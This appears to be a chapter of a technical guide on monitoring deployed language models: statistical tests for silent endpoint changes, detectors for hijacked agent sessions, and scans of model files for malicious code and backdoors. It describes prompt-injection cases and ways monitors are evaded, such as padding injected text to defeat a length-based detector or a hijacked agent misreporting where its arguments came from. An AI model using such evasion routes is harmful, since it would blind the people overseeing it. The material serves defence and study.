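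Waiting for user complaints is a slow way to detect changes in a deployed model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's replies worse in August and early September 2025. The first complaints were hard to tell from the usual variation in user feedback, and Anthropic did not start investigating until late August.

### Recording a baseline

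The retailer can check for changes itself. It chooses a few fixed prompts, called probes, and sends each one many times to the endpoint, the network address through which it queries the model. With every reply, it stores the time, the provider, the stated model version and all its own settings, such as the limit on reply length. Without a record of its settings, it could mistake a change made by one of its own programmers for a change by the provider.

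Testers should send the probes directly to the model. If they sent test tickets through the whole support agent, its answers would also depend on new manuals in the search collection, and the testers could not tell whether the model or the manuals had caused a difference. They can run a smaller set of tickets through the complete agent, with a frozen copy of the documents, to cover its prompts and filters.

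The retailer also needs to know how much the replies vary when nothing has changed. It can collect several batches of replies over a few days and compare them, using the same measure it will use later. A difference that often appears between these batches isn't evidence of a change.

### Why identical requests give different probabilities

Some of the variation is deliberate and depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature zero the model takes the most probable token, but identical requests often still produce different replies because the probabilities themselves vary slightly.

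The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that to 101. Graphics processors keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the result. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) calls varying batch sizes the largest source of the problem. In models divided into experts, other customers' requests can also affect which experts process a token, as *DiFR* (2025) explains.

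Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Beyond Reproducibility* by running the same prompts 50 times alongside other questions. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The pattern was similar on four models and four kinds of processor, and the variation grew with the batch size.

The pattern follows from how a model turns its internal scores into probabilities. If there are only two possible tokens, a small change δ in the difference between their scores changes the probability p of one of them by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.04, a probability of 0.5 changes by 0.01, but a probability of 0.99 changes by only 0.0004.

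Since busy servers run larger batches, the retailer's baseline should include both busy and quiet hours. If the baseline were recorded only at night, the retailer could mistake ordinary Monday morning outputs for those of a new model. Providers can remove much of this variation with software that gives the same result for any batch size, but according to *DiFR* that works only while the hardware and the rest of the software also stay the same.

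### Testing whether two distributions are equal

Because replies normally vary so much, the tester has to check whether the old and new replies come from the same probability distribution, rather than whether individual replies match. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. If P is the distribution of replies at approval and Q is the distribution now, the tester starts by assuming that P = Q and looks for evidence against it.

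Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test for language models. It compares pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. If the model hasn't changed, an old reply should match a new one about as well as it matches another old one. The distance between the two sets is

$$D = \overline{k}_{PP} + \overline{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\overline{k}_{PQ}$$

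where $\overline{k}_{PP}$ is the average number of matches between two old replies, $\overline{k}_{QQ}$ between two new ones, and $\overline{k}_{PQ}$ between an old one and a new one. With invented averages of 12, 12 and 9 matches, D is 6. The tester then calculates a p-value, the probability of a distance at least this large if nothing has changed.

With ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test detected a typical altered model 77.4% of the time, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The alterations included quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test was much worse at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

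Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They accepted an endpoint if its replies fitted either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version of the published weights, since both are common, but 11 of the 31 still failed. One provider's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

A single audit cost less than $1, but hourly monitoring with so many long replies would be expensive. Endpoints that return probabilities allow a much cheaper test.

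### Log-probability tracking

Some providers return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, usually as logarithms. A probability of 0.5 has a log probability of −0.69, and less likely tokens have lower values. Chauvin and colleagues use these in a test with very short requests:

1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens.
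2. Repeat this, for example ten times in each of the two periods.
3. If a token is missing from one of the lists, give it the lowest log probability on that list, since its true value can't be higher.
4. Average each token's log probability within each period.
5. Take the absolute difference between each token's two averages, and average these differences over all tokens. The result is the test statistic S.
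6. Find out how often chance alone would produce an S this large.

The last step is a permutation test. The tester mixes the old and new results together, divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes and calculates S again. After many such divisions, the p-value is the share of them with an S at least as large as the S from the real division. The test works because, if the model hasn't changed, the real division into old and new results is equivalent to a random one.

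Here is a small example with invented numbers. The retailer has four results from each period, and the endpoint returns three tokens:

| Token | Old average | New average | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.60 | −0.70 | 0.10 |
| "It" | −1.30 | −1.10 | 0.20 |
| "You" | −2.40 | −2.50 | 0.10 |

S is (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10) / 3, or about 0.133. Suppose the individual results vary by at most 0.02 around their averages, so the old and new values never overlap. There are 70 ways to divide eight results into two groups of four. Only the real division and the same division with old and new swapped give an S as large as 0.133, so the p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%. This is the lowest p-value possible with four results per period. With ten results per period, there are 184,756 divisions, so the tester tries a random selection of them.

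### How well it works

To evaluate the method, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open models by training them a little further, adding random noise to their weights or deleting some of the weights. Here too, an AUROC of 0.5 would mean that a method did no better than chance at telling the altered models from the originals.

| Method | AUROC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
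|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from a standard knowledge test | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The 95% intervals of the first two rows overlap, so the clearest advantage over the algebra questions is the lower price. At GPT-4.1 prices, $0.14 a year pays for one request an hour, so ten new samples take ten hours to collect. Sending ten requests every hour would still cost about $1.40 a year.

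The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new examples). It was much worse at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources and makes smaller changes. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step. All five models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so larger commercial models might behave differently.

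Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each batch of 24 samples with the previous 24 and recorded a suspected change if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three involved open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable.

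Nobody knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. Two of the providers the researchers contacted did not reply. Two others, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. One of the 37 was probably superficial, since the tokens' text changed but their probabilities did not.

The alarm rule was also far less sensitive than the laboratory test. An S of 1.0 means a typical token has become about 2.7 times more or less likely, so the change in the invented example would not have triggered an alarm. The monitoring therefore probably missed many small changes.

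Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. A dishonest provider could also recognise the letter "x" as a probe and send it to the old model. The retailer can make this harder by occasionally using other prompts, since the choice of prompt made little difference to the results.

### Endpoints that return only text

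At temperature zero, a small change to a model usually leaves its most probable token the same, so the output text doesn't reveal the change. The exception is a prompt for which two tokens are almost exactly tied for most probable. The endpoint sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, and a tiny change to the weights can break the tie. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) call such prompts border inputs and use them in their B3IT detection method.

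To find border inputs, B3IT sends many random short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then samples each of the kept prompts 50 times as a baseline. At every later check, it sends five border inputs three times each and compares the shares of the different answers with the baseline.

One border input is not enough to detect a change reliably. If two tokens are equally likely, three samples from an unchanged model will all be the same a quarter of the time. With five such inputs, the chance that an unchanged model gives three identical samples for every input is about one in 1,000.

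On altered versions of nine open models, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year, which covers a complete check every hour. The best competing method that needs only text reached 0.61 at the same price. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. They then checked 53 endpoints from an earlier selection once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matches an entry in the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model twice the size.

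Border inputs work for only one model, and the tester may have to find new ones after a change. Stability Monitor, described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026), avoids this by sending the same prompts to every endpoint. Each check, or fingerprint, consists of 800 requests with very short replies. It uses another program to convert each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. For each prompt, it calculates the energy distance between the old and new embeddings, which is large if old replies are further from new ones than from each other. It then adds up these distances and uses a permutation test to get a p-value.

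In trials on their own server, Leshin and colleagues changed the model family, the version, the serving software and the precision of the weights, and the next hourly fingerprint detected each change. A drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect. The researchers don't report a long-run false-alarm rate, which a buyer would want to know.

Using the same prompts everywhere also lets testers compare providers. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of the model Kimi K2 on the provider DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, triggered none.

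| Method | What the endpoint must return | Requests per check | Result on commercial endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 250 | 11 of 31 differed from the published weights |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 10 to 24 | 37 suspected changes, none confirmed |
| B3IT | Text at temperature zero | 15 | 8 suspected changes, one matching a changelog |
| Stability Monitor | Text | 800 | One alarm confirmed by the provider |

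### Checking every hour

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable for a single comparison, but if the retailer runs it every hour, it can expect about 438 false alarms a year. Lowering the rate to 0.1% still leaves about nine, and makes each check less likely to detect a real change. Judging each result separately also wastes information, because five slightly suspicious results in a row may be strong evidence of a change even if none is convincing alone.

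Testers can combine the results using e-values. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the model hasn't changed. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) explains it as a bet in which the tester starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the model is the same. If the claim is true, the bets make no profit on average, so ending with much more than $1 is evidence that the model has changed.

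The tester can multiply the e-values from successive checks, which amounts to betting the whole fortune again each time. If nothing has changed, the probability that the product ever exceeds 1/α is at most α. This is Ville's inequality, which *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) states for this kind of repeated test. With a threshold of 1,000, the retailer can look at the result every hour indefinitely with at most a 0.1% chance of ever getting a false alarm.

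A p-value can be converted into an e-value. One of the formulas that Vovk and Wang give is

$$e = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{p}}$$

A p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 0.5 becomes 0.71. Five consecutive p-values of 0.01 give e-values whose product is 3,125, which passes the threshold of 1,000.

Multiplying e-values is valid only if each bet is fair given everything that came before. This is a problem when every check uses the same baseline. If the baseline sample is unusual, all later comparisons come out too extreme, and the tester counts one accident as new evidence every hour. Stability Monitor combines evidence from comparisons with a shared baseline, and Leshin and colleagues don't explain how they deal with this. Averaging e-values is valid however they depend on each other, but the guarantee then covers only a check planned in advance, not repeated hourly checks. A large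 baseline reduces the problem. Comparing separate pairs of new batches avoids it but can miss a slow drift.

A long quiet period also makes the product of e-values very small, so it reacts slowly when a change finally comes. Cumulative-sum charts (CUSUM), which go back to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page, solve this by never letting old good results count in the model's favour. In a form given by Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, the running total after check n is

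$$M_n = e_n \cdot \max(M_{n-1}, 1)$$

Suppose a check raises a flag 5% of the time if the model is unchanged and 50% of the time if it has changed. The e-value of a result is its probability if the model has changed divided by its probability if it hasn't, so a flag has an e-value of 0.5/0.05 = 10 and the absence of a flag has one of 0.5/0.95 = 0.53. After ten hours without a flag, the simple product is about 0.0016 and takes six flags in a row to reach 1,000, while the CUSUM total takes three.

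The trade-off is a weaker guarantee, because a CUSUM chart that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm. Shin and colleagues measure the average time until the first false alarm. With a threshold of 1,000, that average is at least 1,000 checks, or about six weeks of hourly monitoring. A retailer that checks hourly and wants an average of at least a year before the first false alarm needs a threshold of 8,760.

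### Changed or harmful

An alarm means the outputs have changed, but the change may be harmless. In December 2025, Stability Monitor raised an alarm for the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. A model update or an attacker's tampering could have produced the same alarm. The size of the change is only a rough guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two endpoints' outputs explained about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy on programming tasks differed.

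A small difference may matter a lot if someone has planted a hidden trigger in the model. The probes won't contain the trigger, but they might still detect the change, because fine-tuning usually affects behaviour well beyond the subject of the training data. Gao and colleagues found that training a model on programming examples measurably changed how it continued Wikipedia articles. However, they did not test hidden triggers, and an attacker could use a method like LoRA that is harder to detect. These tests also compare whole sets of replies, so they can't show whether one customer's session was abnormal.

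Several audits from 2026 ask the narrower question of whether a provider has substituted a different model. They try to ignore changes that an honest provider might make:

- *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions tested on 16 endpoints and raised no false alarm in 16 comparisons of a model with itself.
- Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, treat the many legitimate ways of running a model as one group. Their audit met its false-alarm limit on all 26 honest endpoints and detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests.
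- *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that largely ignores a change of temperature but can detect a different model. It could also tell apart endpoints that ran the same model at different precision, but they belonged to different providers, so precision may not have been the reason.

These audits suit a customer who suspects fraud. The retailer also needs a more sensitive test, because the provider could change how the retailer's agent treats hostile tickets by adding instructions, without substituting the model.

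### After an alarm

The retailer should first repeat the probes, if possible from another account, and check whether its own settings have changed. It can then read the provider's changelog and ask the provider what happened. A reply may take days or never come, so the retailer should meanwhile limit what the agent can do, for instance by having a person approve outgoing emails. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists similar responses, including switching to a fallback system and suspending a single feature.

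The retailer then needs to find out whether the change matters for this agent. It can run its fixed attack set and a sample of ordinary tickets, and compare attack success, false refusals, correct answers and tokens per ticket with their values at approval. It should take particular care with any filter whose threshold it set using the old model's outputs. Xie points out that guarantees based on old calibration may have to be suspended and rebuilt after such a change. After a bigger change, the retailer should run the fuller set of tests it would use before a release.

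If the old model is still available, the tester can compare it directly with the new one. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a betting test that gives each prompt to both models, scores the replies for a chosen behaviour and raises an alarm when the scores differ by more than a set tolerance. A tolerance above zero lets the retailer ignore harmless differences in wording. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the retailer can compare the new model only with the replies it stored, which is a good reason to store complete replies and not just scores.

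The retailer should replace the approved baseline only after these tests have passed. Stability Monitor replaces its baseline automatically after every alarm, which is sensible for recording a history of changes. But if the retailer treated each new baseline as approved, an attacker's altered model would count as normal from the next check. If the retailer compared each day only with the day before, a model could also drift a long way in steps too small to raise an alarm.

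The new baseline needs fresh samples from several days, and B3IT probably needs new border inputs too. The retailer should keep the old baseline because a provider may undo an update, and it is much easier to approve a return to a tested state than a change to another unknown one. For endpoints that alternate between two configurations, the retailer can test both, keep a baseline for each, and raise an alarm only when the replies fit neither, as Gao and colleagues did with the two versions of Llama's weights. If an endpoint changes at nearly every check, as DeepInfra's did, no baseline will stay valid for long, and the retailer may do better to choose another provider.

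## Detecting abnormal behaviour in operation

The endpoint checks could easily miss a single hijacked session, so to find one the retailer has to examine individual traces and pick out those that don't look like normal work. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) separates this task, in which nobody knows yet whether anything has gone wrong, from failure diagnosis, which looks for the cause of a known failure.

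### What a session reveals

| What the monitor records | An ordinary ticket | A reason for suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names and order | The agent reads the ticket, searches past cases and emails the customer | The agent calls the password tool |
| Arguments | The email goes to the customer's address | The address appears nowhere in the case |
| Responses | The parcel service returns a delivery date | The delivery note contains an order to the agent |
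| Data flow | The address comes from the customer record | The address comes from the text of an old ticket |
| Timing and resource use | Five tool calls in half a minute | 200 tool calls |

Tracking data flow can distinguish sessions that otherwise look the same. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) records whether each tool-call argument came from the user's request, a trusted source or an untrusted one. In one test, a user asks the agent to delete a calendar event, and an injected instruction directs it to email a colleague called Lily. Other users have good reasons to email Lily, so a list of permitted addresses would either allow the attack or break legitimate tasks. Agent-Sentry registers that the address came from an untrusted tool result, and a judging model then determines that the user never asked for an email. However, Agent-Sentry relies on the agent to report where its arguments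 came from. It checks some of these reports against the source text, but a hijacked agent might still mislead it.

A gateway between the agent and its tools can record calls, arguments and responses, but usually not the user's request. *ADR* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) describes a system at Uber that runs on employees' computers and also collects the request, the agent's written reasoning and a list of installed software. If an employee asks for a summary of a ticket and the agent reads login keys and contacts a website, the mismatch between the request and these actions reveals the attack. The records are themselves sensitive, so Uber removes passwords from them where it can, lets only security staff read them and keeps them for 13 months.

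### Rules, templates and statistics

A rule states what the agent may do, such as "email only the customer on the case". Staff can understand an alert from a rule immediately, but the rule covers only what its author thought of. A template comes from past traces. If the support agent has always searched the manuals before replying, a reply without a search doesn't fit the template. A statistical model combines many features into one score and can pick up combinations that nobody would have written a rule for, though somebody still has to choose the score that triggers an alert.

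Sequeira and Iqbal compared a statistical classifier with rules that a program built from hand-written patterns. Both detectors passed doubtful calls to the same further checks. On tasks like those used to build them, the classifier allowed 96.4% of legitimate sessions and blocked 96.8% of attacks, while the rules allowed 89.3% and blocked 95.3%. On an unfamiliar set of tasks, however, the classifier allowed only 64.4% of legitimate sessions, compared with 79.1% for the rules.

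The retailer also has to choose what to train its detector on. A detector trained only on normal sessions can flag new attacks, but it may also flag anything unusual. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested STIDE, an older method that learns the sequences of requests programs normally make to the operating system. STIDE flagged all 55 attacks, but also 58 of 60 ordinary runs. A classifier trained to tell labelled attacks from normal work can ignore harmless oddities, but it may miss a new kind of attack.

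### TraceAegis

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, learn templates from normal traces and use a language model to add conditions to them. One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments:

1. A gateway records the tool calls. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, the agent fetches a list of symptom keywords, asks which departments fit, and fetches the checklists for orthopaedics and psychiatry.
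2. TraceAegis assigns each tool to a level, based on its position in many traces. The keyword tool is on level 1 and the recommendation tool on level 2. The department tools share level 3 because they can come in any order.
3. It splits each trace into units with one tool per level. The example gives two units, one ending in orthopaedics and one in psychiatry. An unusual pair of departments therefore doesn't count as abnormal if each unit is familiar.
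4. A language model writes a rule for each unit, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics", and merges similar rules, so that arm pain may lead there too.
5. When a new trace arrives, TraceAegis checks whether its units have occurred before. If they have, the language model checks the conditions. Foot pain that leads to the ear, nose and throat department passes the first check and fails the second.

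The benchmark has 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each of two agents, the clinic agent and one that submits purchase requests. Half of the abnormal traces contain an unfamiliar sequence of calls, and the other half contain a familiar sequence with the wrong content. On the clinic agent, TraceAegis with the model DeepSeek-V3 found 96.3% of the abnormal traces, while DeepSeek-V3 alone found 77.7%. Without the levels, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 70.8%. Abnormal traces with familiar sequences were harder to detect on the purchasing agent, where the best versions missed 20 of 150.

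Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on a technology company's agent that looks for code vulnerabilities. The company's red team tampered with the agent's work, for example by making it write the report before running the final checks. TraceAegis detected 132 of these 140 anomalies, but the paper gives no false-alarm count for this trial. On the clinic agent, the published figures imply about ten false alarms in 300 normal traces, or 3.3%. All three agents follow a largely fixed workflow. The support agent has more freedom, so its templates would probably be less stable.

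### Metadata and content in tool-call traffic

Zavrak (2026) investigated which features make it possible to detect attacks in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*. The main dataset has 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions, covering 80 tasks such as managing files and calendars. Zavrak represents each session as a graph whose nodes are tool calls. Links connect consecutive calls and any two calls where text from the earlier call's response appears in the later call's arguments.

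In the metadata version, each node holds the tool's name, the length of the response and a number calculated from the arguments. In the content version, it holds embeddings of the arguments and the response. Graph neural networks, which combine each node's features with those of its neighbours, then classify the sessions. Zavrak compared them with simpler methods that ignore the links:

| Detector | Features | AUROC |
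|---|---|---|
| Graph attention network | Metadata | 0.640 |
| Graph attention network | Content | 0.891 |
| GraphSAGE, the best graph network | Content | 0.917 |
| Logistic regression, no graph | Content | 0.917 |
| XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, no graph | Content | 0.975 |

Content matters so much because most of these attacks replace an argument or falsify a response without changing the choice of tools. The graph adds little, since the decision trees did better with only the average and maximum of each embedding feature. Pretraining on unlabelled normal sessions didn't help either. With a tenth of the labels, it reached an AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.800 for ordinary training.

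All these scores come from tests in which no task appeared in both the training and the test sessions. When Zavrak divided the sessions at random instead, the metadata score rose 25.8 points, from 0.640 to 0.898, and the content score rose 10.1 points, to 0.992. The metadata detector had apparently learned to associate particular tools with particular tasks, which does not help it on new tasks.

Even the stricter scores may be too high. All the attacks targeted one model, GLM-4-Flash, while the normal sessions came from eight models, so the detector could have learned GLM-4-Flash's writing style. On a second dataset with shorter sessions, the best AUROC was 0.784. In one run, a graph network found 86.9% of attacks that changed both arguments and responses, but only 36.8% of the 57 that changed arguments alone. A ticket that gets the support agent to swap one email address for another would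 be in the second group, which was harder to detect.

### How far published scores carry over

A detector can score well without recognising hijacked agents, and shared tasks are one of several ways this happens. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained five detectors on a synthetic benchmark called AgentDrift and tested them on recorded AgentDojo runs. None did better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. One of the five, a simple word-based detector, reached 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo. But five fixed phrases from the attack templates appeared in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in no normal trace, so searching for those phrases would have worked just as well.

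The attacker also controls some of the features a detector uses. One detector relied heavily on the length of tool responses, and adding 1,200 characters to the injected text cut its detection rate from 77.1% to 3.3%. Abbasi and colleagues didn't check whether the longer injections would still have fooled an agent.

A monitor trained on neither benchmark generalised much better. Meta's AlignmentCheck prompts a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves the request. It reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo, although Meta had already evaluated it on that benchmark. A retailer choosing a detector should ask whether the detector's training and test data shared tasks, tools or attack templates. The retailer can test a detector on its own traces by holding back whole categories of ticket and families of attack.

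### A model without tools

An image classifier makes no tool calls, so a monitor has to work with the input, the activations (the values calculated inside the network) and the answer. Sateesan and Dushku (2026) built such a monitor, *TERMon*, for small devices. For each inference (one run of the model on one input), it checks eight numbers: two describe the input, three the activations and three the model's confidence. TERMon uses 50,000 clean images to calculate a normal range of each number for each possible answer. It flags an inference if any number falls outside the range for the answer given. Each range leaves out about 0.125% of clean images, which keeps the total for all eight near 1%. On 8,000 new images, the false-positive rate was 1.03%.

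A damaged weight affects every later inference, so TERMon also accumulates flags. It raises an alarm when at least two of the last three inferences have a flag. If each inference gets a flag independently with probability $p$, the probability of an alarm in a given group of three is

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3$$

For the healthy model this is about 0.03%. For the least noticeable harmful fault in the tests, where $p$ was 0.665, it is 74%, and the chance of an alarm within twelve inferences exceeds 99%. At 0.03%, a camera that classifies one image a second would still raise more than ten false alarms a day. By Sateesan and Dushku's calculation, requiring four flags in six inferences would reduce that to about one every three and a half months and would still catch the same fault within twelve inferences 93.6% of the time. The calculation assumes that flags are independent, which may not hold for consecutive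 images from one camera.

Sateesan and Dushku tested TERMon by flipping random bits in the stored weights. Of 18 damaged copies with 32-bit weights, eight classified images as accurately as before, and TERMon flagged about 1% of their inferences. The other ten lost 50 to 74 percentage points of accuracy, and TERMon flagged 66.5% to 100% of their inferences. Ignoring most harmless damage suits a satellite, where restoring a model after every harmless bit flip would use a lot of resources.

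TERMon was much worse at detecting hostile images. It flagged 16.1% of successful PGD attacks and 1.3% of successful attacks from a simpler one-step method, even though the attackers didn't know TERMon existed. The study excludes attackers who design inputs to stay within the ranges, tamper with the eight numbers or switch the monitor off. In the prototype, ordinary software calculates the numbers, so an attacker who controlled that software could supply normal ones. The tests also used only one small classifier and flipped bits at random, whereas a skilled attacker would choose which bits to flip.

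AUROC can mislead. One of the eight features had an AUROC of 0.836 on pictures of house numbers, which the classifier had never been trained to recognise, but caught only 2.8% of those pictures at a 1% false-positive rate.

### Ten attacks in 100,000 sessions

Suppose attackers hijack 10 of the support agent's 100,000 sessions. A detector with 95% recall, the share of attacks it catches, finds 9.5 of them on average. If it also flags 1% of the 99,990 normal sessions, it adds about 1,000 false alerts. Staff then have about 1,009 alerts to read, of which fewer than 10 are real. In general, the share of alerts that are real, called precision, is

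$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of sessions under attack, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false-positive rate. AUROC doesn't depend on $\pi$, so a high value can hide the problem. Abbasi and colleagues, who credit the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson with describing this effect for intrusion detection in 2000, give an example with a detector whose AUROC is 0.879. When 2% of sessions are attacks, it raises 12 false alerts for every real one. In the eleven evaluations they audited, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples.

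These are some ways the retailer might try to improve matters:

| Change to the detector | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.1% | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
| An independent second check confirms 90% of real alerts and 1% of false ones | 8.6 | 10 | 46% |
| The second check confirms 30% of the false alerts | 8.6 | 300 | 2.8% |
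| The detector examines only 1,000 risky sessions, which include all ten attacks | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |

As with stacked filters, a second check adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. A canary in an outgoing message, or an email that the permission check refused, is better evidence than another model's reading of the same angry ticket, because neither depends on how the ticket is worded.

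The last row covers a narrower task. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends concentrating checks on high-value decisions, because attacks make up a larger share of them. For the support agent, these might be the sessions in which it emails an address that isn't in the customer's record.

Uber's system uses both ideas. A model that is cheap to run screens every session, and a second one examines the suspicious ones with access to the tools' source code, company policies and a list of known attacks. Of the alerts that reached human analysts, 34% were real threats, 17% were real but harmless, mostly caused by the company's own security testers, and 49% were false. Precision was far above 1% partly because employees exposed passwords and keys fairly often. A narrower check that only looks for text in the format of a password or key was right in 206 of 212 cases (97.2%),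 but it can't detect a hijacked agent that leaks a customer's address in plain words.

On Uber's benchmark, the full system caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms in 260 normal tasks. But by the earlier calculation for clean results, 260 tasks only rule out false-positive rates above about 1.1%. At 10,000 sessions a day, the system could still raise up to about 115 false alerts.

The retailer should also check whether a false-positive rate is per call or per session. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a 5% rate per call led to at least one flag in 59% of episodes. The figure would have been 69% if the flags were independent, but they clustered in the same episodes. With a stricter threshold, set to halt at most one harmless episode in twenty, the detector caught only 26% of the leaking episodes by their first leak.

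### When the baseline is wrong or out of date

A detector that learns from past traces treats whatever they contain as normal. If an attacker has already hijacked the support agent when the retailer collects its baseline, the hijack becomes part of the template. TraceAegis is particularly vulnerable because new traces can add relations between tools but never remove them, so one bad trace could make a harmful sequence acceptable until somebody rebuilds the template without it. The retailer should therefore start with traces from its own tests, where it wrote every input, and add real sessions only after staff have reviewed them. It should also record which traces support each pattern so that it can undo mistakes.

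Legitimate new work causes the opposite problem, false alarms. If the retailer starts selling spare parts and gives the agent a stock tool, every ticket that uses the tool may look abnormal. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding tool names from their detectors. With all names hidden, one detector's false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. When they also hid a fifth of the names at random during training, the rate stayed between 5% and 7%. Before releasing a new feature, the retailer can run test tickets through it and add the resulting traces to the baseline.

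Updating the baseline automatically is as risky here as it is for the model itself, because an attacker can submit slightly stranger tickets each week until a harmful one passes. The retailer should again keep the approved baseline for comparison. The sequential tests described earlier can add up small departures from it.

Some attacks leave nothing unusual to detect. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that their judging model won't reliably catch a fake invoice that differs from a real one only in the account number. The user asked the agent to pay the invoice, and the agent used the right tool in the usual order. To catch the fake, the retailer needs either information from outside the session, such as the account number the supplier gave when it signed its contract, or a person who approves payments to new accounts.

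### Replaying attacks to test the detector

A detector can stop working without anyone noticing, for instance because a software update renamed the tools in the log. The retailer can check for this by replaying old traces, which means sending the recorded calls to the detector in their original order and seeing which ones it flags. Sequeira and Iqbal tested every version of Agent-Sentry this way. Rerunning the agents for each version would have introduced chance differences in their behaviour, which would have obscured the differences between versions.

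The retailer can test its detector on traces it already has. In the staged test with the coffee machine, the agent tried to email the canary code six times. A working detector should flag those six sessions but not a set of difficult, legitimate ones, such as long complaints that quote a password-reset email. The retailer should keep some attacks out of the training data, since a detector may recognise only the attacks it was trained on. It should also vary the attacks' wording and length, because padding worked well against one detector. Of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, only one tested attackers who adapt to the detector.

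Li and colleagues at Uber rerun two benchmarks before changing their detector's models or prompts. They have also staged a publicly known attack in which a malicious email automatically creates a ticket with hidden instructions, and their system flagged the injection, the theft of credentials and the outgoing data. A live exercise like this tests things that a replay skips, such as whether the logs arrive and how long an alert takes to reach somebody. Uber collects its records hourly, and many credentials had left the company before an alert appeared. Uber therefore moved the password check into the coding tools, where the check can block a prompt before it is sent.

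## Checking model files and weights by scanning and by observed execution

If the retailer downloads an open model instead of renting one, no provider can change the weights without the retailer's knowledge. But the retailer then has to open a stranger's file on its own computer, and that file can do harm before the model answers any tickets. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two dangers. An attacker can put malicious code that attacks the computer in the model's files, or train a hidden behaviour into the weights, which changes the model's answers.

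### Files that run code

Many models come in Python's pickle format. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the loader follows one by one to rebuild an object in memory. Some of these instructions import a function and call it. A legitimate file might call the function that turns stored numbers into a table of weights, but a malicious file can call one that runs operating-system commands as soon as somebody loads the model.

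Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *PickleBall* that about 44.9% of popular repositories (those with at least 1,000 downloads a month) on Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, contained pickle files. The newer SafeTensors format is much safer because it stores only weights. However, the user then needs separate code to build the network, and that code can be malicious too.

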